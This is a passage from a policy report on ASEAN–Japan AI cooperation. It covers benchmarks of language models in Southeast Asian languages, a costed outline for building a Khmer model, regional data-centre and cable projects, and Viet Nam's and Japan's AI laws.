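| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.2 / 96.5 / 96.4 | 87.9 / 85.2 / 81.7 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 98.8 / 96.4 / 95.4 | 87.1 / 84.3 / 80.3 | 2.6 / 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 96.4 / 93.3 / 92.8 | 73.8 / 68.1 / 65.8 | 2.4 / 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google, downloadable) | 96.0 / 91.7 / 83.6 | 85.5 / 79.9 / 73.9 | 2.9 / 6.1 |
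| SEA-LION v4 27B (regional) | 96.0 / 92.7 / 83.8 | 85.6 / 80.1 / 74.4 | 3.0 / 6.0 |
| Sailor2 20B (regional) | 92.8 / 87.7 / 77.6 | 74.7 / 57.4 / 46.1 | 4.6 / 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, downloadable) | 87.6 / 67.3 / 38.8 | 71.1 / 62.9 / 37.2 | 5.9 / 14.8 |

In mathematics, the three commercial models score at most one percentage point lower in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scores more than 28 points lower. GPT-5.6 Luna's results on the passages were weak in English too, so they have little to do with Southeast Asia. The task was to copy the answer word for word from the passage, and the model often paraphrased it.

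The group averages overstate performance in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, because the low-resource group also contains languages such as Malay, which uses the Latin alphabet and was SEA-LION's highest-scoring language on SEA-HELM. Han and colleagues therefore looked at two models language by language. Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 92 per cent in mathematics and 83 per cent in science in all 12 languages. The lowest scores on the passages were in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, all under 75. Part of the problem was that models often wrote Western digits where the passage used the local script's numerals, so the answer was no longer an exact copy.

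The same study found that models usually reasoned at least as well when told to reason in English, with larger gains in low-resource languages. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well either way in mathematics. Because the questions were mostly translated from English, these scores show that a model can follow Lao well enough to solve a math problem, but they are little evidence of whether it would be useful for questions about Laos itself.

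### General models against regional ones

One objection to the ministers' complaint is that the region may not need its own models if leading general models already work well in these languages. The DeepSEA results support that objection, but Google's researchers ran the test and Google's models scored highest, so independent results are important.

Aung and colleagues, several of them at AI Singapore, tested AI models in Burmese on 3,920 items across seven tasks, including translation, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Native speakers checked the material, and the prompts were in Burmese. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.4 and GPT-5 scored 66.5. The best SEA-LION model scored 49.6, and the two Sailor2 models scored 11.7 and 8.6. OpenAI's models improved quickly between generations, with GPT-5 scoring 15 points higher than GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both.

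The newest scores are for Khmer, the language Japan chose for its first project with Cambodia. Loem and colleagues at the Japanese company Preferred Networks published them in November 2026. One of the researchers, a native Khmer speaker, wrote 50 questions on subjects from the Cambodian school curriculum. One question is why the Tonle Sap lake changes size between seasons, and another is about the uses of the *krama*, the Khmer scarf. Nineteen models each answered every question ten times.

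Many tests use another LLM to mark the answers, but an LLM may be an unreliable judge of Khmer. The researchers instead collected 18,274 reference answers from nine models, filtered them with keyword rules, and compared each new answer with them. Each answer's score was the average of three measures: how closely its phrasing resembled the references, how much of it also appeared in them, and whether it contained the keywords that a correct answer needs.

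Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.875, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.853 and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.837. The four regional models, two of which are versions of SEA-LION, scored between 0.280 and 0.349. The gap was widest on keywords, where Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.75 and the best regional model scored 0.12.

The order of these three leading models means little. The Khmer speaker ranked answers without knowing which model had written them, and when two leading models were compared, the automatic scores agreed with the speaker's ranking only 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Agreement rose to 97 per cent when a leading model was compared with a small regional one. The reference answers came partly from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, which helped related models, but the researchers put that kind of advantage at about 0.03 to 0.05, far less than the gap of 0.5.

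The regional models' size is a better reason for caution. All four were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They were also older than SEA-LION v4.8, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. Google's Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download, scored 0.712, so a mid-sized model can do much better. Small size also lowers the scores of commercial models, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 0.651. The result shows that these four regional models are far behind, but not that regional training is pointless.

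Comparing a regional model with the general model it was built on gives a fairer idea of what the extra training achieves, and the results are mixed. SEA-LION v4.8 improved greatly on Nvidia's Nemotron. On DeepSEA, SEA-LION v4 27B performed almost the same as Gemma 3 27B, the model AI Singapore built it from. In the Burmese tests, the Gemma-based SEA-LION model scored one point less than Gemma itself, while the best Qwen-based one scored about five points more than the standard Qwen 3 of that size. Extra training seems to help most where the original model was weak.

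The complaint about language is therefore largely out of date for Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai. For Burmese and Khmer, it no longer applies to the most capable commercial models, but it still applies to many of the small models that a ministry or local company could afford to run itself. Lao is less certain. The DeepSEA scores are encouraging, but there are no Lao results comparable to the November Khmer results.

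The ministers' two wishes therefore conflict. American companies own the models that handle Khmer best, so a government that put quality first would rely more on foreign systems. In their Fulcrum commentary, Tan and Koga name SEA-LION, Malaysia's ILMU and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI as examples of sovereign AI, meaning AI under a country's own control. But the SEA-LION models in the tests above were all built on foreign models, including Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.

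That is still a weaker form of dependence than renting a commercial service, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own machines even if the supplier changes its prices or closes the service. It would still rely on foreign companies for the next generation of models. Downloadable models can also perform well. A large Qwen model scored 66.4 in the Burmese tests, level with GPT-5, although a model of that size needs expensive hardware.

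### Knowledge of local life

A model can write fluent Thai and still misinterpret what a Thai speaker means. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of sentences. For each pair, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or could be either true or false. In one example, Dan buys a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second sentence says that he bought a bedding item. The second sentence contradicts the first because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian.

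The test has 2,160 items about Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. Each item is available in English and in a language of the country it covers. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to write the items from Wikipedia topics, and 27 annotators from the eight countries checked and corrected them. To make a harder set, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rewrite items that a simpler program could solve from the wording alone.

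Across 17 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, the average score in the local languages was 81.9 out of 100 on the normal set and 70.3 on the hard set. In English, the averages were 84.1 and 70.9. The models did best on musical instruments, food and landmarks, and worst on local languages and on science and technology.

Every item appears in two languages, which helps to separate language problems from gaps in knowledge. If a model answers correctly in English but not in Thai, the problem is probably the language, and if it is wrong in both, it probably lacks the cultural knowledge. Depending on the model, between 8 and 26 per cent of all answers were wrong in both languages, with about 9 to 11 per cent for the best models. On some items about laksa, a noodle soup, every model failed to tell the sour kind from the spicy kind.

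Chomphooyod and colleagues conclude that missing cultural knowledge is the main cause of failure, but one of their experiments makes this less clear. When they gave Gemma 3 27B a short summary of the relevant topic, its score in the local languages rose from 87.2 to 90.0 on the normal set, but only from 76.9 to 77.6 on the hard set. If missing facts were the whole problem, the summary should have helped more on the hard set, where the model did worse. Some of the difficulty must come from the way the hard items are built. Parts of the test are also only loosely about culture, since the science and technology category includes the telecoms company Singtel and the television channel AXN.

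Laos is not among the eight countries. *LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) partly fills that gap with more than 17,000 items on Lao culture, the school curriculum and translation between Lao, Chinese and English. Even strong models did worse than human experts on it, especially in cultural reasoning and accurate translation. Those models are now at least a year old, so newer ones may do better, given how quickly the Burmese scores rose.

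The evidence therefore best supports the part of the complaint about cultural knowledge. The problem affects both strong and weak models, and it persists when the user switches to English. Regional training helps a little. On the hard set, an 8-billion-parameter SEA-LION model scored about five points more than the Qwen model it was built from, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored less than one point more than Gemma.

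### Can a model's origin sway its users?

Tuoi Tre News went further than Hayashi's quoted remarks, arguing that LLMs reflect the values of their countries of origin and so may influence the thinking of people elsewhere without their realising it. Tan and Koga make the milder claim that, without local input, the values of advanced societies such as the United States and China will continue to shape AI. Both articles argue their point without giving measurements.

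The Tuoi Tre News claim is true only if models from different countries express different values and users change their views as a result without noticing. The benchmarks above test none of these conditions. A wrong answer about a durian shows a gap in knowledge, but a model could answer every question about Thai food correctly and still express American views on family duty or free speech.

KALAHI, a set of Filipino questions within SEA-HELM, comes closest of these tests to measuring values. Filipino speakers helped write its everyday situations, and the model has to respond in a way that suits local expectations. SEA-LION v4.8 scored 71.7 on the Filipino culture section that includes KALAHI, compared with 53.1 for the Nvidia model it is built on. This suggests that further training can change how well a model fits local norms, though the section also includes factual questions.

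Researchers could test the first step more directly by asking a model questions from a national values survey and comparing its answers with those of the country's people. They would need to ask in both English and the local language, since a model may answer differently in each. To test the rest of the claim, they would need to randomly assign people to different models, measure their opinions before and after using them, and ask whether they noticed any slant.

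Such a study would also have to define a model's country of origin. AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION on both American and Chinese models. If the base model's origin determines values, those versions should answer questions about politics or religion differently, even though they share a developer. Comparing their answers would be an easy first check.

The ministers' remedy in paragraph 5 of the joint statement is models that respect the "values" of the ASEAN countries, but they did not say whose values they meant. A model that matched the survey answers of a country's people could differ sharply from one that followed its government's position, and a developer could describe either as respecting national values.

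## How would Japan help build an AI model for Khmer or another national language?

Khmer is the only language for which reporters described a specific agreement at the Hanoi meeting. On 16 January 2026, Jiji Press wrote that Japan had "signed a memorandum with Cambodia" on developing a Khmer LLM. Official accounts from the two governments confirm that their ministers signed something, but do not confirm that it was about a Khmer model.

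### What Japan and Cambodia signed

Yoshimasa Hayashi and Chea Vandeth signed "Joint Minutes on Cooperation for Development of the Digital Economy and Society in Cambodia". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said their purpose was to strengthen digital cooperation and did not mention Khmer or language models. *Minister Chea Vandeth Led the Ministry Delegation* (2026), from Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications, does not mention them either. It lists AI as a subject alongside 5G, blockchain, cloud computing and digital government, but the list also covers a memorandum that Chea Vandeth signed with Malaysia, so it is unclear which subjects belong to which document.

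The title was not new. In December 2023, Chea Vandeth signed Joint Minutes on the same subject with an earlier Japanese minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The ministry's Work Plan 2026 lists those minutes under 5G mobile networks, next to a pilot project in Cambodia. The January document therefore seems to renew a broad digital agreement, perhaps with AI added.

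In an April feature in Tuoi Tre News, Jiji made the weaker claim that the two ministers met in Hanoi and "agreed to cooperate" on a Khmer model. Both accounts could be true if Khmer is one item in the minutes. Neither ministry appears to have published the text, so it is safest to describe the deal as a broad digital agreement that reportedly includes a Khmer model.

*ASEAN, Japan envision joint AI development*, VietnamPlus' summary of Tan and Koga's Fulcrum commentary, says they accepted the memorandum as reported and called it "modest in scale". That is a reasonable guess, but no budget, model size or completion date is public.

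The two ministers met again in Tokyo in March 2026, during a meeting of the Friends Group. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026) reported that they discussed "the progress of cooperation" under the January document, but it did not describe any progress. On the same trip, Chea Vandeth met with three Japanese companies, Nippon Koei, Magna Wireless and NextMake. Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodian Minister Explores Digital Cooperation with Japanese Firms* describes these meetings as talks on digital infrastructure. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the agreement has led to a Khmer model, a collection of Khmer text or the naming of a developer.

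Several Japanese organisations could do the work. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which is under the communications ministry, has spent years building up language data. In February 2026 it began joint research on LLM safety with SB Intuitions, which makes a Japanese model called Sarashina. NICT (2026) said it would contribute language resources and methods for suppressing inappropriate output, while SB Intuitions would contribute its experience of building models, using SoftBank's computers. A Khmer project could divide the work similarly. Preferred Networks has already written a Khmer test, and Elyza has worked on Thai. But nobody has publicly connected any of these organisations with the Cambodian agreement.

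Japan has made more definite arrangements elsewhere. Its National Institute of Informatics (NII) signed a memorandum on LLM research with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the BharatGen Technology Foundation, effective from 1 July 2026. According to NII (2026), the agreement is between the organisations that would do the research, whereas the Cambodian document is between two ministries.

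On 2 May 2026 Hayashi signed a memorandum with Vu Hai Quan, Viet Nam's science and technology minister. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation* (2026), lists large language models among the memorandum's subjects and cites the Hanoi joint statement as part of its background. The same day, the two countries' prime ministers agreed to work towards AI models that reflect Viet Nam's language and culture, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Japan-Viet Nam Summit Meeting* (2026).

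They also agreed on a list of priorities, which contains Japan's most specific offer so far. In Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *日・ベトナム間における科学技術・イノベーション・デジタルトランスフォーメーション及び経済安全保障分野の優先協力事項リスト* (2026), Japan says it is ready to provide computing resources, knowledge and development know-how for LLMs in Asian languages. Japan does not specify how much computing it would provide, or to whom. Later that month, Japan signed a declaration of intent on AI cooperation with the Philippines, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in *Signing of Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026).

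### Cambodia's earlier project with Singapore

Cambodians were already working on a Khmer model before the January 2026 agreement. In January 2025 AI Forum Cambodia, led by Chhem Siriwat, signed a memorandum with AI Singapore to improve Khmer in the SEA-LION models. The signatories were a forum and a research institute, although The Better Cambodia, drawing on the Khmer Times, described the memorandum as an agreement between Cambodia and Singapore.

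William Tjhi of AI Singapore said at the signing that the existing model's basic Khmer was too weak for it to follow advanced instructions, so the project would begin by gathering raw text. The team planned to convert PDF documents and transcribe speech recordings.

Khmer was still a weak point in SEA-LION well over a year later, both in the training data for version 4.8 and in the November 2026 test results of two older versions. This suggests that a memorandum and a willing developer are not enough to produce a model that handles Khmer well. It doesn't show whether the Cambodian project failed, because the text it collected may not have gone into those models.

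Japanese researchers could add Khmer text and test questions to the Singaporean project, and both teams could use the results. If they worked separately, they would probably scan many of the same books.

### Building the model

A Khmer project would almost certainly start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such a model can already reason, write code and answer in English. Developers would have to teach it much more Khmer without destroying those abilities.

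The developers would begin by collecting text from websites, newspapers, school textbooks, government documents and broadcasts. Many older Khmer digital files use fonts that store Khmer letters under the codes for Latin ones, so a program that extracts the text produces gibberish. Scanned pages need character recognition software that can handle Khmer's stacked consonants. The developers would then have to filter out duplicates, advertisements and bad machine translations, and a Khmer reader would have to check samples to see whether the filters work.

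They would also need the right to use the text. Japanese copyright law allows copying for data analysis, including AI training, unless it would unreasonably harm the owner's interests, and Singapore has a similar exception. Cambodia's copyright law dates from 2003, before LLMs existed. Training on the same collection could therefore be legally safer in Japan than in Cambodia. Written licences from publishers and broadcasters would avoid much of this uncertainty. They could also allow the project to share the text with other developers, which a legal exception for training may not.

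The next decision is whether to extend the tokeniser, since most tokenisers split Khmer into too many pieces. Developers can train a small tokeniser on Khmer text and add its most useful entries to the existing vocabulary. They commonly set the model's starting numbers for each new token to the average of those for the pieces it replaces. In an 8-billion-parameter model that stores 4,096 numbers per token for reading and another 4,096 for writing, 10,000 Khmer tokens would add about 82 million parameters, or 1 per cent of the model.

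This takes little computing power and makes the finished model faster in Khmer. But the new numbers start as rough guesses, and the model needs a lot of Khmer text to correct them. If there is very little text, keeping the old tokeniser may be better.

In continued training, the model again learns to predict the next token, but from a mixture of text with much more Khmer. Developers keep English and computer code in the mixture because a model trained on only one language for a long time loses part of what it learned before. They can also include Khmer texts paired with English translations, which helps the model connect Khmer words with facts it learned in English.

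The next step is instruction tuning, in which the developers train the model on thousands of example requests with good answers. Translating English examples is the quickest way to get them, but the model then learns to answer questions about American topics, such as US tax forms, in slightly unnatural Khmer. Examples written by Cambodian teachers, nurses and officials would take longer to collect but be more useful. Many developers also have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

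Native speakers should also evaluate the result, using questions the developers kept out of the training text. They should judge blind, as in the November test, and include the base model in the comparison. The developers also need to repeat the original English and mathematics tests to see what abilities the model has lost.

### How much computing does it take?

A training run takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

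Training an existing 8-billion-parameter model on another 50 billion tokens would take 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One GPU would need 6 million seconds, or about 1,700 hours. The table compares this with training a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. The price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour is only an illustration.

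| | Continuing an existing model | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 50 billion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| GPU-hours | about 1,700 | 500,000 |
| Time on 64 GPUs | about 26 hours | almost 11 months |
| Cost at 2 dollars per GPU-hour | about 3,300 dollars | 1 million dollars |

The actual cost would be higher because teams make trial runs and mistakes, but even ten attempts would cost only about 33,000 dollars. A much larger model, with 70 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of further training, would take about 58,000 GPU-hours, or about 117,000 dollars at the same price, which a ministry could afford.

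Finding 50 billion tokens of Khmer would be much harder. If a long book contains 200,000 tokens, that is the equivalent of 250,000 books. The project would have to fill much of the training data with other languages and repeat its Khmer text, with smaller gains from each repetition.

The project would also take a lot of human work. If Khmer speakers write 20,000 instruction examples and spend ten minutes on each, the writing alone takes more than 3,300 hours, and someone else still has to check the examples. Having a model write them would save less time than it does in English, because the downloadable models in the November test produced few usable Khmer answers. The project also needs engineers who can choose the mix of training data and notice when training is going wrong, and few of them read Khmer.

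The computing that Japan offered in May would therefore cover the cheapest part of a first Khmer model. Japan's offer of know-how could help more, particularly if it includes engineers who stay with the project and money for Cambodian writers and editors.

### What earlier projects achieved

Other developers in Asia have tried both methods.

| Model | Starting point | Training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
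| SEA-LION v1 (Singapore, 2023) | From scratch, 3 and 7 billion parameters | about 980 billion tokens | AI Singapore built later versions on foreign models |
| SEA-LION v2 (Singapore, 2024) | Meta's Llama 3, 8 billion | about 48 billion tokens | Better than Llama 3 in several regional languages |
| Sahabat-AI (Indonesia, 2024) | SEA-LION versions of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 | about 50 billion tokens | Better than its starting models in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese |
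| ILMU (Malaysia, 2025) | Not disclosed at launch | Not disclosed at launch | Ahead of GPT-4o on Malay exam questions, according to its developer |
| Swallow (Japan, 2023) | Meta's Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | about 100 billion tokens | Large gains in Japanese question answering, some loss in English |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan, 2024) | From scratch, 172 billion parameters | about 2.1 trillion tokens | Ahead of GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests, according to NII |

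AI Singapore's switch to building on an existing model is the most useful precedent for Cambodia. It trained its first models on nearly a trillion tokens, and they were soon out of date. For the second version, it took a stronger American model and trained it further on about a twentieth as much text. It increased this further training to about 200 billion tokens for the third version.

Sony's work with AI Singapore is the closest example of a Japanese company helping with a Southeast Asian model. In September 2024 its subsidiary Sony Research signed a memorandum on joint research, and the two sides have been testing AI Singapore's SEA-LION model on languages including Tamil, according to Tuoi Tre News. Sony provided testing and feedback, but AI Singapore remained the developer. Cambodia has no equivalent of AI Singapore, so a Japanese partner would have to do more of the work or help create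 a local team.

Two Indonesian companies, GoTo and Indosat, launched Sahabat-AI. For instruction tuning, they used about 448,000 pairs of requests and answers in Indonesian and nearly 100,000 each in Javanese and Sundanese, far more than the 20,000 in the example above. They had commercial reasons to keep improving the model because they could use it in their own services. It is less clear who would maintain a Khmer model after the first release.

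ILMU comes from the Malaysian company YTL, which presented it as home-grown. Outsiders have too little information about its training to judge how much it draws on foreign models or whether the same method would suit Khmer.

Japan's own projects are the best evidence of what it could teach. The Swallow team, from a national research institute and what was then the Tokyo Institute of Technology, added about 11,000 tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. This cut the number of tokens in Japanese text by over 40 per cent. The larger vocabulary made the model faster but did not clearly improve its answers, so a new tokeniser is more likely to lower a Khmer team's costs than to raise the quality of its model.

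LLM-jp, the project led by NII, took the route that requires more computation. By the 6ND rule, its largest model needed about 900 times as many operations as the Khmer example. Cambodia could most easily adopt the project's openness. NII develops and releases all the components, including the training text and the tests, so another team can study every step.

Swallow's developers could choose from hundreds of billions of characters of Japanese web text, and Indonesian text is plentiful too. These projects show that continued training works when there is plenty of text to train on. They are weaker evidence for Khmer, because the Japanese team would have much less text to work with than it had for Japanese.

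### Would the model still be foreign?

The main objection to this approach is that a Khmer model built on Llama or Qwen is still an American or Chinese model, with additional training in Khmer. Tuoi Tre News contrasted Japan's "made-to-order" approach with the "pre-packaged" AI of the United States and China, but the made-to-order model would probably be built on one of those pre-packaged models. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI was adapted from Singaporean models that were themselves adapted from American ones.

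Open weights reduce dependence on the supplier because a ministry can keep and run its own copy of the model whatever the supplier does. The ministry can also process medical or court records without sending them abroad, and the supplier cannot quietly change the model's behaviour.

A downloaded copy of a base model becomes outdated over time. Developers can download the parameters of Llama or Qwen, but not the full collection of text used to train them, so they can't easily find out what the model learned about Cambodian history or why it refuses certain questions. Further training can change some of the model's behaviour, but not all of it. Some licences also restrict how people may use a model, and the GPUs that run it will usually be of American design.

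Starting from a Japanese model would not solve this, because Cambodia would still depend on a foreign supplier, although with LLM-jp it could at least inspect the training text. A model trained mainly on Japanese and English would also have little Khmer to build on. Training from scratch in Cambodia would avoid foreign weights but would need 15 trillion tokens, nearly all in other languages and mostly from foreign websites.

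The Khmer text, instruction examples and tests can be reused with any base model. If a better one appears in 2028, the developers can repeat the training in days, provided they still have these materials and the right to use them. Ownership of the text therefore matters more to Cambodia's independence than which country the first model came from. If a Japanese company collected the text and kept it, Cambodia would have a Khmer model but would still depend on that company for the next one. A useful agreement would give Cambodia the materials or require that they be published. No public document shows whether the January minutes deal with this.

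Tan and Koga argue, according to VietnamPlus's summary, that the Co-Creation Initiative aims for a degree of autonomy rather than full self-sufficiency. Open weights combined with Cambodian data could provide that autonomy, but they would not meet a stricter definition of sovereign AI, in which a country also controls the chips and the base model.

### Data centres and the FOIP Digital Corridor

ASEAN and Japan also promised, in paragraph 5 of the joint statement, to promote cooperation on "reliable data centers and digital networks" that support AI development. A first Khmer model would need little of this infrastructure. Sixty-four GPUs fit into eight servers, and the team could use machines in Japan or Singapore. Even 50 billion tokens of text would be about 400 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in an hour.

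The need for computing power grows once people start using the model. Generating a token takes about 2N operations, a third as many as training on one, but this work continues for as long as the model is in use. Suppose a million people each use 2,000 tokens a day with the 8-billion-parameter model, and the GPUs run at a tenth of their training efficiency because they are answering many short requests. The service would need about 220 GPU-hours a day, and within eight days it would have used more GPU time than the whole training run. A government that wants to keep those conversations within its borders needs a local data centre with reliable electricity.

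Japan is helping Cambodia build a national data centre, one of five Japanese-backed digital projects that Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications discussed with a Japanese delegation in January 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the support as a grant for facilities and equipment, and the centre as the core of Cambodia's digital government. The centre is meant for government records and could later host a language model only if it has GPUs and enough power and cooling for them. The aid programme predates the Hanoi statement, so it is not a result of paragraph 5.

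In July 2026 a Chinese company called Beijing Star AI proposed an "ASEAN Regional Intelligent Computing Centre" in Cambodia, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Chinese Tech Firm Proposes Four Major AI Projects in Cambodia* (2026). The company specialises in AI-generated film and video. If the centre were built, a Khmer model with Japanese support could run on Chinese-owned machines.

Japan's record outside Cambodia is stronger in networks than in data centres. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2026), gives two examples of data centre projects abroad, one in Uzbekistan and one in India, both outside ASEAN. For Southeast Asia, the ministry cites a submarine cable project worth about 400 million dollars. JICT, a Japanese public-private fund, agreed to provide up to 78 million dollars of that in investment and other support.

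On 23 January 2026, eight days after the Hanoi meeting, the ministry approved JICT's support for more cables, connecting Japan, Malaysia and Singapore (*Approval of JICT's Decision Regarding the Target Project*, 2026). w.media's *NTT Data, Sumitomo, JA Mitsui Leasing to build 8,100km subsea cable* describes a system planned by three Japanese companies, which may be the same project. JICT must have applied before 23 January, so the project was probably in preparation well before the ministers adopted paragraph 5.

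Prime Minister Takaichi brought such projects together under a new name in a speech in Hanoi on 2 May 2026. The speech updated the "Free and Open Indo-Pacific" (FOIP), the foreign policy that Shinzo Abe introduced in 2016. Takaichi (2026), in *Bài phát biểu chính sách của Thủ tướng TAKAICHI Sanae*, proposed a "FOIP Digital Corridor Concept" of undersea cables, satellite communications, all-optical networks and Open RAN. An all-optical network carries data as light for as much of the journey as possible, which saves power and time. Open RAN lets mobile operators combine equipment from different manufacturers in one network.

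In the same speech she argued that few countries can now secure on their own enough computing, data infrastructure and skilled people, and invited Viet Nam and others to develop native-language AI with Japan. The corridor would help mainly by connecting users to data centres in other countries. A student in a Cambodian province could use a model running in Singapore or Tokyo without long delays. But better cables also make it easier to use Gemini or ChatGPT, so the corridor gives local models no advantage over foreign ones.

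Takaichi gave no budget, routes or dates for the corridor, and much of what she listed was already under way. Japan had run Open RAN pilots in Thailand, the Philippines and Cambodia before the speech. The communications ministry reports that in Indonesia, Japanese and local companies signed a commercial contract in 2025 for a home internet service using the technology.

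## What would cooperation on AI laws and guidelines involve?

A team that builds a Vietnamese or Khmer model with Japanese help must follow the rules of every country where it offers the model. Those rules differ widely because the joint statement leaves legislation to each government. Viet Nam has an AI law with inspections and compulsory assessments, Singapore relies mainly on guidance, and Japan has an AI law without penalties.

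Japan could help governments that want to write an AI law, and officials could compare the voluntary guidelines that ASEAN, Japan and the G7 have already published. The joint statement covers the guidelines in much more detail than it covers laws.

### Viet Nam's AI law

Viet Nam's National Assembly passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, five weeks before the Hanoi meeting. The law took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) describes Viet Nam as the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force.

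The law follows the risk-based approach that the ministers favoured in Hanoi. A company's duties depend more on what a system is used for, and how much harm it could cause in that use, than on the technology inside it. A company might have almost no duties when its language model suggests recipes, but many when the same model decides who gets a loan. A government using this approach has to decide how many risk classes to have, who assigns systems to them, and what each class requires. The table gives Viet Nam's choices, from the translation in *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by VGP, the Vietnamese government's news service.

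| Class | Which systems | Before use | Checks by the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Those that could significantly harm life, health, rights or national security | Classification file, notice to the science ministry, conformity assessment | Regular inspections |
| Medium risk | Those that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise they are dealing with AI | Classification file, notice to the science ministry | Reports, random checks or independent assessment |
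| Low risk | All others | No notice required | Only after incidents or complaints, or when safety requires it |

A conformity assessment is a check that the system meets the law's requirements for high-risk AI. These include managing risks, keeping technical records and letting a human intervene. Providers classify their own systems, but officials can order them to reclassify a system or suspend it.

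The law divides these duties among developers, who build or adapt models, providers, who offer systems under their own names, and deployers, who use systems in their work. A Japanese company that fine-tuned a model for Viet Nam and controlled its training data would count as a developer, even if the original model came from Meta or Alibaba. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Viet Nam.

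Vietnam's definition of high-risk AI is broad, but the government has applied it narrowly. On 30 June 2026 it issued a list of high-risk systems, which took effect on 15 August. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), only systems on this list are subject to the duties for high-risk AI. The list has 46 entries, and 31 concern transport, such as self-driving vehicles and automated air traffic control. Many entries apply only if no human reviews the system's output before it takes effect.

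Most of the practical burden of Vietnam's AI law is still to come. Listed systems already in use have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. The law leaves fines to later regulations, so their size is uncertain. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) reports fines of up to 200 million dong, roughly 7,500 dollars, for violations in the digital technology industry from 22 December 2026. These fines may not apply to violations of the AI law, which replaced the AI chapter of the older digital technology law. A large company would probably worry more about an order to suspend its system, because it could easily pay a fine of that size.

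### Other ASEAN countries and Japan

None of the other large ASEAN economies had a comparable law when the ministers met in Hanoi, but several governments were preparing rules:

- **Malaysia** had national guidelines on AI ethics from 2024. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, had said that a bill on AI governance would be ready by mid-2026.
- **Thailand** consulted the public in 2025 on principles for an AI law. Under that draft, the regulator for each sector, such as health or banking, would decide which uses are high-risk.
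- **Indonesia** had a 2023 ministerial circular on AI ethics. In 2025 it published a draft national roadmap and draft ethics guidelines, which it planned to turn into presidential regulations.
- **The Philippines** had several competing bills in Congress, some of which would create a new AI authority.

Singapore relies on guidance. It published a model framework for companies in 2019, added one for generative AI in 2024, and offers software called AI Verify that companies can use to test their own systems. But it passes binding rules for particular problems, such as a 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections.

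Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025. The law's main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. The law created a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister and including the whole cabinet, and required a national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. Companies that use AI must cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and give the companies involved guidance and advice, but the law contains no fines. Japanese companies still face penalties under older laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and medical devices.

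Viet Nam therefore did not copy Japan. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says that the Vietnamese law took many of its concepts from the European Union's AI Act. The law is not a copy of the European one either, because it also promotes Viet Nam's own AI industry, with a development fund, subsidised computing and priority for language models in Vietnamese and in the languages of ethnic minorities.

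Japan has experience in helping its neighbours write laws. From 1999, Japanese professors and judges worked with Cambodian officials, through the aid agency JICA, on a code of civil procedure and a civil code, which Cambodia enacted in 2006 and 2007. For AI, Japan could similarly comment on drafts, lend experts or train the officials who will enforce the rules. But the Cambodian work took eight years, which would be far too long for an AI law. Japan also has little experience of its own with compulsory AI assessments, so it may be more useful to governments that want a light law like its own or are still deciding whether they need one.

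### How would a hospital's diagnosis tool fare?

Suppose a company wants to sell hospitals a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. In Hanoi, the ministers named healthcare as one of the sectors where AI could have a high impact, so one might expect Viet Nam to put the program in its highest class and Japan to leave it largely alone.

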